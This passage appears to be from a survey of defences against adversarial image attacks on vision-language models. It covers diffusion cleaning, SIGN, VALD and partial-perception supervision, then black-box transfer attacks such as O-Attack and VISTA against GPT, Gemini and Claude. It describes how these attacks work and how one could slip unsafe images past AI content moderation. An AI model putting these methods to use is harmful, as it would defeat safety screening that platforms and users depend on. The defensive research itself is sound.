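Robust encoders require retraining, so several teams have built defences that protect multimodal models without changing their weights. These defences clean the image before it reaches the encoder, check for signs of an attack, or compare the model's answer with its answers for altered copies of the image. Most tests use captions, object labels or misleading text in the picture. Only the tests of diffusion-model cleaning use attacked images from the usual VQA datasets.

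### Cleaning with a diffusion model

Random noise weakens an attack on LLaVA, but it also hides part of the picture. A diffusion model can remove the noise again, ideally along with the attacker's pattern. DiffPure, an earlier method for classifiers, adds the same amount of noise to every image. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, present DiffCAP, which chooses the amount for each image. The noisy version of an attacked image at time t is

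$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,z$$

where z is Gaussian noise and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. DiffCAP raises t in small steps and computes CLIP's vector for the image after each one. When two consecutive vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops and lets the diffusion model remove the noise.

| Accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, unaltered | TextVQA, 4/255 |
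|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| CLIPure | 73.3% | 2.1% | 36.1% | 1.4% |
| DiffPure | 67.3% | 66.0% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 70.3% | 68.5% | 28.3% | 28.9% |

With DiffCAP, accuracy is nearly the same on attacked and unaltered images, so the remaining loss comes almost entirely from the cleaning. The loss is largest for text, with DiffCAP lowering LLaVA's TextVQA score by about a quarter and DiffPure lowering it by more than 40%. This is probably because the diffusion model has to guess the details that the noise covered. Wrong guesses matter more in text than in textures such as grass, because one wrong letter can change a word.

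CLIPure works for CLIP but fails in LLaVA because it corrects only CLIP's single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA's language model uses the patch vectors. With CLIPure, CLIP correctly classifies 84.6% of attacked images on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. ATAC changes the same single vector, so it would presumably fail in LLaVA too unless it were adapted to patches.

The comparison with FARE favours the cleaning methods, because the attack on FARE targeted FARE's own weights while the attack on DiffCAP ignored the defence. Fu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack at 8/255 on 100 images per dataset. Like the attack on MAC, it ran the defence at every step but left it out of the gradient calculation. LLaVA still scored 65.4% on VQAv2 and 24.3% on TextVQA, or 66.9% and 21.7% when the attack averaged over three noisy runs.

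These results are encouraging, but the test was probably too easy. The ordinary attack in this experiment left undefended LLaVA with 23.4% accuracy on VQAv2, while the attack in the table reduced it to 0% with half the budget. The adaptive attack also used only 50 steps and a rough gradient.

Fu and colleagues prove that enough noise restores a classifier's original label, but their guarantee does not cover the noise levels they use. It requires

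$$\sigma > \frac{2\,\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

Here σ is the noise strength relative to the picture, δ is the attacker's change, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Under noise, the right label must have a probability of at least p<sub>1</sub>, and every other label at most p<sub>2</sub>. If an attacker changes every value of a 224×224 colour image by 4/255, the length of δ is about 6.1. Even with p<sub>1</sub> at 99% and p<sub>2</sub> at 1%, σ would have to exceed 2.6 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is enough noise to hide any picture. DiffPure's setting corresponds to a σ of at most 0.26, and DiffCAP usually stops adding noise earlier.

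DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per image and DiffPure 2.3.

### SIGN: replacing one pixel in 200

SIGN alters far less of the picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs*, start from the observation that a vision encoder responds more strongly at some positions than at others, largely regardless of what the picture shows. They use this pattern to decide which pixels to replace:

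1. Run 200 unlabelled photographs through the encoder once, and average the length of the vectors at each patch position over all layers and photographs.
2. Stretch the resulting map to the size of the incoming image, which gives each pixel u a value P(u).
3. Measure how far each pixel differs from the median of its neighbourhood, averaged over the three colours. This is the anomaly score A(u).
4. Combine the two values into one score per pixel.
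5. Select the 0.5% of pixels with the highest scores, skipping any whose neighbourhood already contains its quota of selected pixels.
6. Replace each selected pixel with the average of its unselected neighbours.

In symbols, the map for patch i and the combined score are

$$s_i = \frac{1}{BL}\sum_{m=1}^{B}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|E_\ell(x_i^{(m)})\big\|_2, \qquad q(u) = \lambda P(u) + (1-\lambda)A(u)$$

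where B is the number of photographs, L is the number of layers and E<sub>ℓ</sub> gives the encoder's vectors in layer ℓ. The weight λ sets the influence of the map. For a LLaVA-1.5 image of 336 by 336 pixels, SIGN replaces about 560 of the 113,000 pixels. This takes 0.16 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIGN on two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. The attacks were designed to make the models produce harmful content, a fixed wrong label, or endless repetition. SIGN's average defence success rate was above 87%. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised the rate from 30% to 86%.

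In the test of misleading answers, an attack counts as successful only if the reply contains the attacker's label, so a reply with some other wrong label counts as a successful defence by SIGN. The tests of FARE showed that preventing one chosen label is much easier than keeping answers correct. SIGN's 200 test images come from ImageNet and from collections of scenes, pets and faces, not from a VQA dataset.

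On unaltered images from the same four collections, SIGN lowered no model's average success by more than half a percentage point. Text could be more sensitive because thin strokes differ sharply from the median of their surroundings, which makes SIGN likely to select pixels from small letters. The quota limits the damage, but a test on TextVQA would show whether any letters become unreadable.

It is surprising that SIGN works, because it replaces only 0.5% of the pixels and leaves the rest as the attacker set them. The attacks may be fragile, as they were when Chen and colleagues shifted attacked images by three pixels. If so, an attacker who expected the replacements could look for a perturbation that survives them. The SIGN paper does not state the perturbation budgets, so it is hard to judge how strong the attacks were.

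Zhang and colleagues tried to adapt existing attacks to SIGN, but report that optimisation was unstable and produced no images that worked consistently. They did not test this systematically. They think SIGN is hard to attack because it selects different pixels for each image. But an attacker could run SIGN at every step and ignore it when computing the gradient, as Fu and colleagues did with DiffCAP. An attacker could also estimate the map well from ten photographs.

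### VALD: detecting attacks in stages

Most images that people upload are harmless, so cleaning all of them wastes time and loses some detail. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) present a defence that reserves most of its work for suspicious images. It makes ten altered copies of each image, using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and runs them through the vision encoder together. If the copies' vectors are, on average, close enough to the original's, the model answers as usual. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean images pass.

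For each remaining image, the multimodal model describes the original and all ten copies. A small text model then compares the meanings of the 11 descriptions. If they agree, VALD keeps the description of the original. If not, a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, writes a new description from the details that recur, without access to the image.

All the tests are on captioning. The table shows how close in meaning LLaVA's captions were to human captions for 1,000 COCO photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Higher scores are better. SmoothVLM, a defence from 2024, queries the model on copies of the image with randomly masked pixels and picks an answer from the majority.

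| Caption score | No defence | SmoothVLM | FARE | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.672 | 0.723 |
| MF-ii attack | 0.268 | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.716 |
| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.653 | 0.586 | 0.701 |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.667 | 0.517 | 0.673 |

Across three models, VALD detected at least 91% of the attacked images and passed 93% to 96% of the clean ones. When 5% of the images were attacked, about 43% of its alarms were false. If attacks were as rare as one image in 1,000, the same error rates would make about 40 of every 41 alarms false. False alarms add time but reduce accuracy little, because the later stages still produce a good caption. An image that passes the first check takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence, and the full procedure takes 22.9 seconds.

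M-Attack optimises its pattern over random crops. Against this attack, VALD scored 0.359 when it used only crops, no better than with no defence, and 0.707 when it used only blurred copies. TAPT and R-TPT also make their views by cropping, so an attack of this kind might weaken them without targeting them. However, their crops are often much smaller than VALD's, which keep at least 85% of each side.

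Kadvil and colleagues did not design an attack against VALD itself. An attacker could try to keep the copies' vectors close to the original's, much as the Avoid attack did against ATAC. If this worked, the image would pass the first check and skip the rest of the defence.

VALD would need changes before it could answer questions reliably. Its second check uses a model that compares the meanings of whole sentences, which may treat "two" and "three" as similar, so the check could miss the difference. The final stage also fails when most copies lead to the same mistake. For one noisy picture of two motorcycles, most descriptions mentioned three, and so did the final caption. The language model rejected the correct number as a possible effect of cropping. A caption with the wrong number can still get a high similarity score, but the same error would make the answer to a counting question wrong.

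### Partial-perception supervision

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision*, use a model's answers about cropped images to question its answer about the whole image. Their method, DPS, makes three crops: the centre of the image, a random part, and a part that GPT-4o mini selects. The multimodal model describes each crop and answers the question from it. DPS then gives the model a summary of these replies with the whole image, and asks it to analyse the image again and answer the question.

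DPS needs no gradients or internal vectors, so anyone can use it on a closed model, even by hand in a chat window. It takes about five queries and 71 seconds per question.

Zhou and colleagues found that misleading hints rarely changed a model's answer on an unaltered picture but often did on an attacked one. They describe the effect of the crops with a formula that multiplies the probability of each answer T by its agreement φ with the text T<sub>c</sub> from the crops:

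$$P_{\text{DPS}}(T \mid x', T_c) = \frac{P(T \mid x')\,\varphi(T, T_c)}{\sum_{T'} P(T' \mid x')\,\varphi(T', T_c)}$$

To see when this works, suppose there are two possible answers, and the text from the crops has an agreement of 0.9 with one and 0.2 with the other.

| | Right answer before | Crops favour | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 95% | The wrong answer | 81% |
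| Mild attack | 30% | The right answer | 66% |
| Strong attack | 1% | The right answer | 4% |

Poor crops do little harm when the model is confident and right, and good crops can overcome a mild attack. But even good crops barely help when the attack has made the model almost certain of a wrong answer, which is what targeted pixel attacks are designed to do.

The paper's attacks on answers are of a different kind and come from three datasets. One has objects beside handwritten labels that give the wrong name, another has photographs of pets under a sentence naming the wrong breed, and the third has naturally confusing pictures. Zhou and colleagues used only examples that had already fooled the model.

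| Average attack success rate | Qwen-VL-Plus | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a possible attack | 96% | 90% | 89% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 78% | 86% | 74% |
| SmoothVLM | 91% | 76% | 88% |
| DPS with one random crop | 48% | 51% | 60% |
| DPS with three crops | 31% | 39% | 39% |

The abstract of the 2025 conference version gives an average reduction in attack success rate of 76.3%, but this includes tests on harmful content. For misleading pictures alone, the rates in the table are 61% to 69% below the starting point. These lower rates may also make the answers seem more accurate than they are. In the paper's example, the model must decide whether a cat is a Somali or an Abyssinian. If the other pet questions also offer two choices, guessing would give an attack success rate of 50%, and Gemini's rate on this dataset was 49%.

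The crops suit these attacks because the third one removes the attacker's label. The paper describes this crop as showing the main object, but according to the appendix, GPT-4o mini locates any text and keeps the rest of the picture. This would also remove a shop sign the user had asked about, although the model still receives the whole picture at the end.

### When the answer depends on the whole scene

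R-TPT takes a vote across views of an image, which suits classification, but cropping can change the right answer to a question about position or number. DPS avoids this problem on unaltered images by returning to the whole image.

Zhou and colleagues measured the difference on MM-Vet, a set of questions that combine skills such as reading text, arithmetic and judging positions. They tested a version of DPS with an added safety check.

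| Score on unaltered images | No defence | SmoothVLM | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus, all questions | 57.3 | 47.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus, positions | 55.2 | 42.1 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, all questions | 69.3 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, positions | 67.2 | 49.1 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, all questions | 68.8 | 53.1 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, positions | 78.1 | 55.1 | 79.5 |

DPS barely lowered the two stronger models' scores on questions about positions, but it lowered Qwen-VL-Plus's score by ten points. A model apparently has to be good enough to reject bad hints. In one puzzle, Gemini had to work out a new meaning for the multiplication sign from four examples. All three crops cut off part of the puzzle and led to wrong rules. Gemini checked each rule against the full picture, rejected all three and found the correct rule, although it had failed without the crops.

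Attacks are harder to correct with crops when the answer depends on the whole scene. Suppose a photograph shows five apples and an attack makes the model count seven. If no crop contains all five, the crops can give the model reason to doubt its answer but not the correct number, so it has to count again in the attacked picture. The attacks in the paper mostly involve a single object that fits into a crop, so they do not test this case.

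### Pixel attacks on DPS

Zhou and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack, and they say failures most often come from attacks that survive cropping. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) provides an independent test, using pixel changes that inject an attacker's instruction. The attack targeted the weights of MiniGPT-4, an older open model, and was not designed against DPS.

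| Attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DPS | 57.8% | 82.5% |
| JPEG compression | 7.8% | 22.3% |
| SmoothVLM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

SmoothVLM outperforms DPS against faint adversarial patterns, the reverse of their ranking in the tests with misleading text. SmoothVLM masks random pixels, which breaks up a faint pattern but leaves a written label readable, whereas DPS crops the image, which can remove the label. DPS also passes the complete attacked image to the model again at the end, so the pattern can still affect the answer. Part of DPS's poor result may be due to MiniGPT-4, since Kadvil and colleagues point out that DPS relies on a powerful model to weigh the conflicting descriptions.

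Cleaning the picture before the last query might combine the strengths of both approaches, but it could also remove text the question is about. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Zhou and colleagues found that diffusion-based cleaning alone cut the success rate of the handwritten-label attack to 33%, close to the 25% for DPS. Since these labels are ordinary writing and not faint noise, the cleaning probably worked by making them harder to read.

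## Transfer attacks on GPT, Gemini and Claude

Most of the pixel attacks described so far used the target model's weights. The weights of GPT, Gemini and Claude are secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer attacks from open models. In 2023, these attacks worked on a minority of images. By late 2026, the best of them could make leading models describe a scene of the attacker's choice for most images, at least with a fairly large perturbation budget.

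### From Bard to M-Attack

In 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues attacked Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, with images computed using open vision encoders and open multimodal models. Bard described 22% of the images wrongly, with any wrong description counted as a success. They also found that Bard screened images for faces and toxic content, and they got past both filters.

Most later attacks try to make the model give a particular description. The attacker picks a second picture, such as a street market, and alters the first until open models represent it much like the second. The attack succeeds if the closed model then describes a market. M-Attack (2025) does this by matching random crops of the two pictures, and its developers reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. FOA-Attack (2025) also matches the vectors of individual patches. *Pushing the Frontier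 of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version of M-Attack, M-Attack-V2, and tests it on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt the answers can use simpler methods. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (Hościłowicz, 2025) ran ordinary PGD against several open models at once, and the resulting images also disrupted GPT-5.1's answers.

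### Why an image made for CLIP fools other models

Nie, Zhang and colleagues presented O-Attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026). It uses the same three open versions of CLIP as M-Attack and FOA-Attack, and computes the altered image without querying the closed model. In one example, they altered a photograph of a butterfly to resemble a picture of a person in bed with cats, and GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all described someone sleeping among cats.

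The method grew out of a comparison of what happens inside different models. Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two versions of CLIP and two open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and recorded the vectors in the last five layers. One cannot compare vectors from different models directly, because they differ in length and their individual entries have no common meaning. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relationships between photographs instead:

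$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}$$

Each row of X is the vector of one photograph in one layer, minus the average vector. Y contains the vectors of the same photographs in another layer or another model. The product XX<sup>⊤</sup> is a table of how similar each pair of photographs is, and CKA is the cosine similarity between two such tables. CKA is 1 if both layers arrange the photographs in the same way, apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 if the two arrangements have little in common.

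CLIP and the multimodal models were similar across several late layers, and the similarity did not always peak in the last one. Earlier attacks match the target picture only in CLIP's final layer, so they can end up relying on peculiarities of that one model. O-Attack searches for changes to an image that produce a match across many late layers of all three versions of CLIP. Such changes are more likely to affect features that other models also use. With only one version of CLIP, O-Attack succeeded on 60.0% of images on average, compared with 46.2% for FOA-Attack with three.

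This explanation is plausible but incomplete. CKA compares how models arrange ordinary photographs, which does not determine how they react to an attack, and Nie and colleagues concede that a high value does not guarantee transfer. The robust encoder FARE, for example, is trained to keep its vectors for clean pictures close to CLIP's, so the two would presumably have a high CKA, yet attacks move FARE's vectors much less. Outsiders cannot compute CKA for GPT, Gemini and Claude, so the main evidence that these models resemble CLIP in the relevant way is that the attack works on them.

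### O-Attack's success at changing descriptions

Nie and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs from an earlier adversarial-image competition with 1,000 target pictures from COCO and used a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Attack success rate | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
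| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten frontier models | 36.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| Average of 14 other models | 49.1% | 54.0% | 69.6% | 81.7% |

The paper's main tables list the Claude and Gemini models only as "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1". The appendix identifies them as Sonnet and a preview of Flash-Lite, Gemini's cheapest line, so the results do not cover either company's strongest model at the time.

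The closed model describes both the attacked picture and the target picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the score is above 0.5. According to the rating instructions, scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. A successful attack therefore only has to make the closed model name roughly the subject of the target picture, and the rest of the description can be wrong.

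Traces of the original picture often remain. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat so that models would describe it as sheep in a field, Claude described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Responses from some models indicated that something was wrong with the picture. Seed 2.0 Lite, a ByteDance model, described one attacked picture as distorted and another as surreal. It was also the most resistant of the 24 models, with an attack success rate of 49.2%. LLaVA-1.6, whose encoder is a version of CLIP, was the least resistant, at 95.5%.

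The attacks need a larger budget than most of those in the tests of CLIP defences, but O-Attack remains effective at half its usual budget:

| Attack success rate | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, average of six models | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack, average of six models | 14.7% | 34.3% | 46.2% |
| O-Attack, average of six models | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| O-Attack on GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
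| O-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| O-Attack on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |

The individual results for the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests samples of 100 images. Samples of that size are enough to show that O-Attack beats M-Attack and FOA-Attack, but not to rank the three closed models.

Nie and colleagues also asked two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whether pictures contained a certain kind of unsafe content, such as violence or illegal activity. O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 recognised from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised from 65.7% to 1.0%. One model mistook a violent picture for a decorated kitchen. People would still see the violence, so an attacker could use O-Attack to get such pictures past a platform that relied on one of these models to screen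 uploads.

### Question answering

Describing an image and answering questions about it are separate tests, though a model that describes the wrong scene will usually also answer questions wrongly. To test question answering, Nie and colleagues altered 300 pictures from VQAv2 to resemble 300 others, then asked questions paired with the originals.

| VQAv2 accuracy | Unaltered | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
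|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% | 35.9% | 36.8% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 16.1% | 14.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.6% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 22.3% |
| Average of six models | 60.7% | 29.3% | 29.5% | 16.1% |

This test counts how many right answers the model loses, not whether it gives an answer the attacker wanted. If the attack makes the model mistake a man in a yellow shirt for a street market, its answer about the shirt's colour could be almost anything. M-Attack halved these six models' accuracy on questions, although it made them describe the target scene only 39.7% of the time in the test on other pictures. An attack can evidently disrupt a model's reading of the original scene without making it describe the target.

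The scores on unaltered pictures are suspiciously low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 45.2%, while the much older and smaller LLaVA-1.5 scores 78.5% on VQAv2. VQA scoring compares a model's answer with short human answers, so Claude probably lost credit for correct answers that were phrased differently. The relative drop is therefore more informative than the remaining accuracy. O-Attack cut the average score by about 73% and Claude's by about 84%.

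Attacks on a single object leave more questions unaffected. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues attacked the main object in VQAv2 pictures, using open models, in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023). In the strongest attack on LLaVA, the encoder's accuracy at naming that object fell from 89.2% to 0.2%, but LLaVA's accuracy on the questions fell only from 78.4% to 44.6%. They found that the attack did less harm when the question was about something else in the picture. LLaVA could probably also get some answers right from the question alone. O-Attack affects more questions because it changes the whole scene, but this also makes it easier to notice than the single missing truck in *ADVEDM*.

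Nie and colleagues present the VQAv2 results as evidence that the attack carries over to visual reasoning, but most VQAv2 questions ask about something visible in the picture, and few need several steps. A chart would also be a harder test for the attacker. Making a model read 40% instead of 60% from a bar requires more precise control over a small part of the image than replacing a photograph with a rough impression of another scene.

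### VISTA and the disagreement over Claude

Open encoders and a closed model may rely on different parts of a picture, in which case some of an attack's pixel changes fall in the wrong places. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, address this problem with VISTA, an attack from October 2026. VISTA covers parts of the picture, asks a multimodal model what the picture shows, and concentrates the pixel changes where covering affects the answers most. The attacker can query the closed model itself, using 121 queries per image, or the open model Qwen3-VL.

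Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used 100 image pairs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful if the similarity score was at least 0.3, a looser threshold than the 0.5 used in tests of O-Attack.

| Attack success rate | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, no queries to the closed model | 93% | 81% | 64% |
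| VISTA, 121 queries | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| VISTA, 121 queries, threshold of 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |

The headline figure of 97% applies only to GPT-5 and only with the looser threshold, though human judgments give that threshold some support. Three annotators judged that 77.7% of 300 answers from the version without queries matched the target, close to the automatic rate of 79.3%.

Each target picture had three keywords, which give a better sense of how much of the target the models described. With 121 queries, the descriptions contained at least one keyword in 78% to 91% of cases, depending on the model, but all three in only 13% to 22%. The models mostly identified the target's subject but missed its details. On GPT-5, M-Attack conveyed more detail than VISTA, with at least two keywords appearing in 63% of cases compared with 39%.

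With only 100 pairs, VISTA's lead of one percentage point on GPT-5 and Gemini could easily be chance, so its advantage depends on the Claude results, where the two papers contradict each other. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a 9% success rate for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Nie and colleagues report 42.8% for the same attack, model and budget. The looser threshold should have produced the higher figure. Sampling error alone does not explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the 9% is 4.8% to 16.2%. The papers show a similar gap for FOA-Attack, reporting 20% and 50.2% respectively.

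Results also differ at smaller budgets. At 8/255, VISTA succeeded on 82% of images with GPT-5 and 46% with Gemini, but only 5% with Claude. O-Attack reached 40% on Claude at that budget under the stricter threshold. O-Attack may be much stronger, but that would not explain the disagreement over M-Attack. Differences in the open models used, image preparation and the closed model's settings could all contribute. It is therefore too early to say whether Claude is harder to attack than GPT and Gemini.

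### Newer models

Neither the O-Attack paper nor the VISTA paper includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model in December 2026. Nie and colleagues warn against assuming that a result for one model version holds for others in the same family.

Newer models may still be vulnerable to adapted attacks even when older attacks succeed less often on them. M-Attack's success rate fell from over 90% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4, though differences in how the studies measured success may explain part of this fall. O-Attack then reached 77.2% on GPT-5.4 using the same open models as M-Attack.

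### Simple changes to the picture

Nie and colleagues tested no defence apart from longer reasoning, which did not reliably help. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried eight simple changes to the picture before the closed model received it, on 50 images:

| VISTA's success rate | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90% to 94% | 90% to 96% |
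| Resizing, two sizes | 90% to 92% | 94% to 96% |
| Random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

JPEG compression and resizing made no clear difference, since each image accounts for two percentage points here. The median filter and averaging, which both smooth the picture, helped more, as did noise. VISTA still succeeded on more than half of the images without being adapted to any of these defences. A provider would also need to know how often the models described the original scene correctly after the change and how much worse they became on unaltered pictures, but the test leaves these out.

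The companies' image processing seems to offer little protection. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 attacked images by hand to the chat websites of all three companies, and 92% of the attempts succeeded. That is higher than the 79% average in their main test of the same version of VISTA, perhaps because they selected the images.

JPEG compression worked well in the tests on MiniGPT-4 but was weak against transfer attacks, so tests with other attacks may not show how well a defence will work against these. Attacks built for transfer have to work across different models, which seems to make them withstand some changes to the image as well.

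O-Attack might also survive blurring better than M-Attack did in the tests of VALD, because Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's pattern outlines the target's objects more clearly, while M-Attack's has more scattered fine detail.

### What a provider could add

Besides altering the picture, a provider can replace the model's encoder with a robust one. This is the most thorough option, but the evidence that it stops transfer attacks is mixed. FARE protected LLaVA almost completely against adversarial images computed on ordinary LLaVA, but only partly against M-Attack, which is designed to transfer. Encoders with large-scale adversarial pretraining should do better, since the most robust ΔCLIP model resisted nearly all targeted attacks at 16/255 even when the attacker had its weights. Researchers could test this by running O-Attack, whose code is public, against LLaVA with such an encoder.

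Test-time prompt tuning looks less suitable. TAPT's alignment loss can help when an attack pushes an image's vectors away from those of ordinary pictures. But O-Attack pushes them towards those of a real photograph of another scene, so they may still match the stored averages. The entropy loss also has little effect once a model confidently classifies the attacked image as cats, because there is little entropy left to reduce. The adversarially trained starting prompts might still help, but they do not depend on tuning at test time.

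VALD looks more promising because it undid most of the damage M-Attack did to LLaVA's captions, but the provider would have to accept a delay of about 20 seconds for suspicious images.

Limiting the number of queries would do little to stop these attacks. VISTA loses only four to six percentage points when it sends no queries to the closed model, and O-Attack needs none.

### What a user could do

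The simplest protection for someone looking at a single picture is to compare it with the model's description, since a person who sees a butterfly won't believe the picture shows cats. The danger is greater when software handles pictures that nobody looks at, as in content moderation or when an AI agent browses the web.

Developers who use a closed model through its API can automate part of this check by comparing the model's descriptions of the original image and a blurred copy, and having a person look at the image if the descriptions differ. This would miss many attacks, given how often VISTA survived smoothing.

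Rewording the request has little effect on the attack's success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four ways of asking for a description, and the success rate on each model varied by at most three percentage points.

Checking an answer with another company's model offers limited protection, because one image can fool several models in the same way. If O-Attack's successes on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were independent, about half of the images would fool all three (0.772 × 0.816 × 0.809 ≈ 0.51). The real share is probably higher, since an image that fools one model is likely to fool the others.

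## Longer reasoning as a defence

Frontier models already have one test-time defence, which is to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Lengthening this reasoning doesn't change the model's weights or the image, and developers can often do it with a single setting.

### The case for more reasoning

The best evidence for this defence comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which attacked the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how long they reasoned. Most of the tests used text. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions. In most of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned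 for longer. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest level of reasoning effort and 22.6 at the highest.

The models had no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about the attacks. Longer reasoning also tends to improve answers to ordinary questions, whereas robust encoders and image cleaning often make them worse. By the earlier estimates, writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a twentieth of the computation of prompt tuning on 64 views, although the user would wait at least 14 seconds.

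The web-page test suggests that reasoning could help against legible instructions in a picture, where the model has to decide which text to obey. But longer reasoning has limits even with text. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that it also helps smaller open models, but makes them less robust if the attacker can access the reasoning steps. Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long at a given setting, apparently because it was stuck in unproductive loops.

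Their image experiment showed a much smaller benefit. They asked o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, to classify pictures, with the class labels in the prompt. The pictures came from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that Dong, Chen and colleagues had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Bard, as well as from the unaltered originals and ImageNet-A. Unlike most of the text tests, this one used special prompting for robustness.

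Accuracy generally rose with reasoning on all three sets. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate on Attack-Bard fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning, so accuracy rose from 54% to 61%. Some of this gain may reflect better classification in general, since o1-v also improved on the unaltered photographs. The attack was also not a hard test, because the images dated from 2023 and were designed to fool a different model. Zaremba and colleagues left stronger image attacks to future work.

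### Stronger attacks on newer models

Nie and colleagues repeated the test in September 2026 with O-Attack, which makes one scene resemble another to the encoder. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra-high. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the attack's success. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort, and the average similarity between the model's description and the target scene rose from 0.601 to 0.649. In one example, GPT-5.5 resisted the attack when it answered directly but described the target scene after high-effort reasoning.

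The sample again appears to be about 100 images, which is too few to show that reasoning strengthens the attack but enough to rule out strong protection. The scoring may also have contributed to the rise, because a model that reasons longer may write a fuller description that matches more of the target.

Zhao and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons about images, had little protection against their attack, M-Attack-V2. The attack succeeded on 98% of images at 16/255, with the looser similarity threshold of 0.3. In some cases o3 detected suspicious artefacts, but its final answer still matched the attacker's scene. The same attack succeeded on 60% of images with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. All three models ran at low reasoning effort, so these differences are not evidence about longer reasoning.

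### The 2024 study of chain-of-thought reasoning

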